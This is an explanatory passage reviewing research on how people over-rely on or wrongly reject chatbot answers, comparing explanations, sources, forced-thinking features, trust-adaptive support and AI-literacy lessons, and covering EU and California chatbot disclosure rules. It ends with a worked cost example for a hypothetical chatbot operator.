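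How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". These figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones, but at these rates almost everyone would reject a right answer that an assistant introduced with "maybe", and most people would still rely on a wrong one introduced with "fairly sure".

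### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let people check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, a fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, links to three sources, both, or neither.

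| Form of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When people saw the answer alone, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made both kinds of answer more persuasive. Adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The 6-point rise could be chance, but sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently.

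The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a chatbot gives. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on one. When people did click, they still accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 76 percent when they had links but didn't use them. People chose when to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

People probably overstate how much they use sources. In the experiment on medical questions, participants said they had used their own reading of the links for 64 to 72 percent of answers, but they opened a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the links.

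Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Visible contradictions seem to help people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of the answers that had them.

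Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but this remains untested. Their result covers only wrong answers, because none of the right answers had a contradictory explanation. A careless slip in the explanation of a right answer might lose people's trust just as easily.

### Making people think first

People can also miss errors because they see the AI's suggestion before they have thought about the question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think, with a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement.

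One feature hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked a button, another made them decide first and then let them change their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. The figures below are for the task of picking out the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
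|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct choices on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The drop from 64 to 48 percent looks like a success, yet people's overall score hardly moved. The researchers did not report how often people accepted right suggestions, but the other figures give an estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so

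overall score = 0.75 × (score when the AI was right) + 0.25 × (score when the AI was wrong)

For people who saw the suggestion at once, 56 = 0.75x + 0.25 × 8, so x is 72 percent. For those who had to think first, 57 = 0.75x + 0.25 × 27, so x is about 67 percent. Forcing people to think probably cost about 5 right suggestions in every 100 while preventing them from following 16 wrong ones in every 100. (The published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted, so the cost is only a rough estimate and could be due to chance.)

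That trade-off is good when the AI is often wrong, but it gets worse as the AI improves, because there are fewer wrong suggestions to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, then out of 100 suggestions, people would follow about one fewer of the 5 wrong ones and reject about five more of the 95 right ones.

### Support that depends on the user's trust

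A pause before every answer slows down careful people as well as careless ones. *Adjust for Trust* describes a way to intervene only when a user's trust is very high or very low. As in its study of doctors, people learned the correct answer after each question and then rated their trust in the AI. The next piece of advice came with reasons to believe it if the rating was below 5 out of 10, and with reasons it might be wrong if the rating was above 8.

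In one experiment with a real language model, 30 people used an assistant that adapted its behaviour and 30 used one that never did. The results cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

| | Fixed assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted when trust was low | 35% | 56% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final choices when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

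The method helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all moments of low or high trust, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rose from about 17 to 32 percentage points. Neither of the first two rows is enough to show this, because each could leave out a harmful effect. For example, people with low trust might also have accepted more wrong answers.

The timing of corrections mattered. Always giving doctors reasons to believe the AI made their diagnoses less accurate, and in one version of the science quiz, people with high trust did worse with constant counterarguments than with none. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking didn't help, perhaps because it gave people no new reason to believe the answer.

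This method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot because it depends on users rating their trust after every question and learning the right answer each time. The researchers tried to infer trust from session records instead, but their best estimates correlated only about 0.5 with users' ratings. High trust is also sometimes justified, and a reliable chatbot that argued against itself whenever a user trusted it would be a nuisance.

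### Lessons and the continued influence effect

Teaching people about AI might have a more lasting effect than changing the product. In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested a short lesson by randomly assigning some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

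The students accepted 52 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and reading a short lesson did not significantly reduce that share. Students who read it also ignored more of the right recommendations. Both results probably occurred because the lesson gave students a reason to doubt ChatGPT without helping them find the faulty step in a puzzle. The study tested only one short text, so the results may not apply to a full course.

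Corrections may also fail because of the way people remember them. The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep using information in their reasoning after learning that it was false. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had actually been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the thick smoke.

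Fewer people blamed the paint if the reports also supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson. The usual explanation is that people prefer an account of events with no gaps. If a correction only rules out the paint as the cause of the fire, people have no explanation for the smoke, so they go back to blaming the paint.

The same could apply to mental models of AI. Eve, from the earlier example, thought a chatbot was a search engine that talks. If she reads only that this is wrong, she has no other explanation for where the answers come from and may keep assuming that the chatbot looked up each book title. It might help her more to read that a chatbot without a search tool writes titles that resemble real ones, and that it is most likely to invent them when little has been written on the subject. She could then understand both its good and bad answers and know which titles to check.

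This is a reasonable prediction, but it seems that no one has tested it directly on descriptions of AI systems. Researchers could show everyone the same exaggerated launch post, then tell one group that the claim was false, give a second group a better explanation of the system and leave a third uncorrected. They would need to count the right and wrong answers each group accepted, preferably some weeks later. Puppart and Aru's result is a reason for caution, because their text did explain how ChatGPT works. A replacement explanation probably has to help users predict errors on the task at hand, and knowing about training data and word prediction does little to help someone spot a mistake in a maths puzzle.

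### What the law makes chatbots disclose

Two laws in force in 2026 require some chatbots to be identified as AI. The chatbot provisions in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design their systems to tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

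California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but exempts bots that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to a chatbot even when no one would mistake it for a human. By default, it must also repeat this at least every three hours of continued use and remind the minor to take a break.

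Neither of these rules requires a chatbot to say how often it is wrong, or about what. Knowing that an assistant is an AI does not seem to be enough for people to trust it the right amount. Theta's users knew they were reading an AI's answers and still accepted 68 to 83 percent of the wrong ones. In the experiment Hedrih reported, policy messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as with an expert's name.

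The laws may still serve their main purposes, which are to prevent deception and to protect children who become attached to a chatbot. California's repeated notices also avoid the problem of warnings that people read once and forget. A similar reminder about accuracy might help adults if it listed the assistant's weaknesses, but the law doesn't require one.

### Two corrections on 100 answers

Suppose Nora runs a chatbot that gives short answers to yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of every 100 right. She has room to add either an explanation or a set of sources to each answer. If her users behave like the people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the acceptance rates measured there give these results.

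| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 53.8 | 62.6 | 58.7 |
| Right answers rejected | 26.2 | 17.4 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15.6 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| Users' final answers that are right | 58.1 | 66.0 | 65.1 |

The last row adds the right answers people accept to the wrong ones they reject, since rejecting a wrong yes leaves them with a correct no. The explanation leads to the most correct final answers, slightly more than sources do, even though people accept one more wrong answer with it than with no help. Sources are the only addition that reduces both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

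Nora's choice depends on how often her chatbot is right. Compared with users shown sources, users shown explanations give 4.8 more right answers for every 100 questions the chatbot gets right and 14.6 fewer for every 100 it gets wrong. Sources therefore lead to more right answers overall if the chatbot is right less than about 75 percent of the time. Her users would probably not behave exactly like Kim's participants, who faced unusually hard questions and an assistant that was wrong half the time.

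The choice also depends on what a mistake costs. Let c be the harm of accepting a wrong answer, measured in units of the harm of rejecting a right one. For 100 answers from Nora's chatbot,

harm with explanations = 17.4 + 16.6c

harm with sources = 21.3 + 13.6c

The two totals are equal when c is about 1.3. For film trivia, accepting a wrong answer does about as much harm as missing a right one, so Nora should add explanations. For questions about whether two medicines are safe together, accepting a wrong answer might be ten times as harmful as missing a right one. The totals would then be about 183 with explanations and 157 with sources, so she should add sources.
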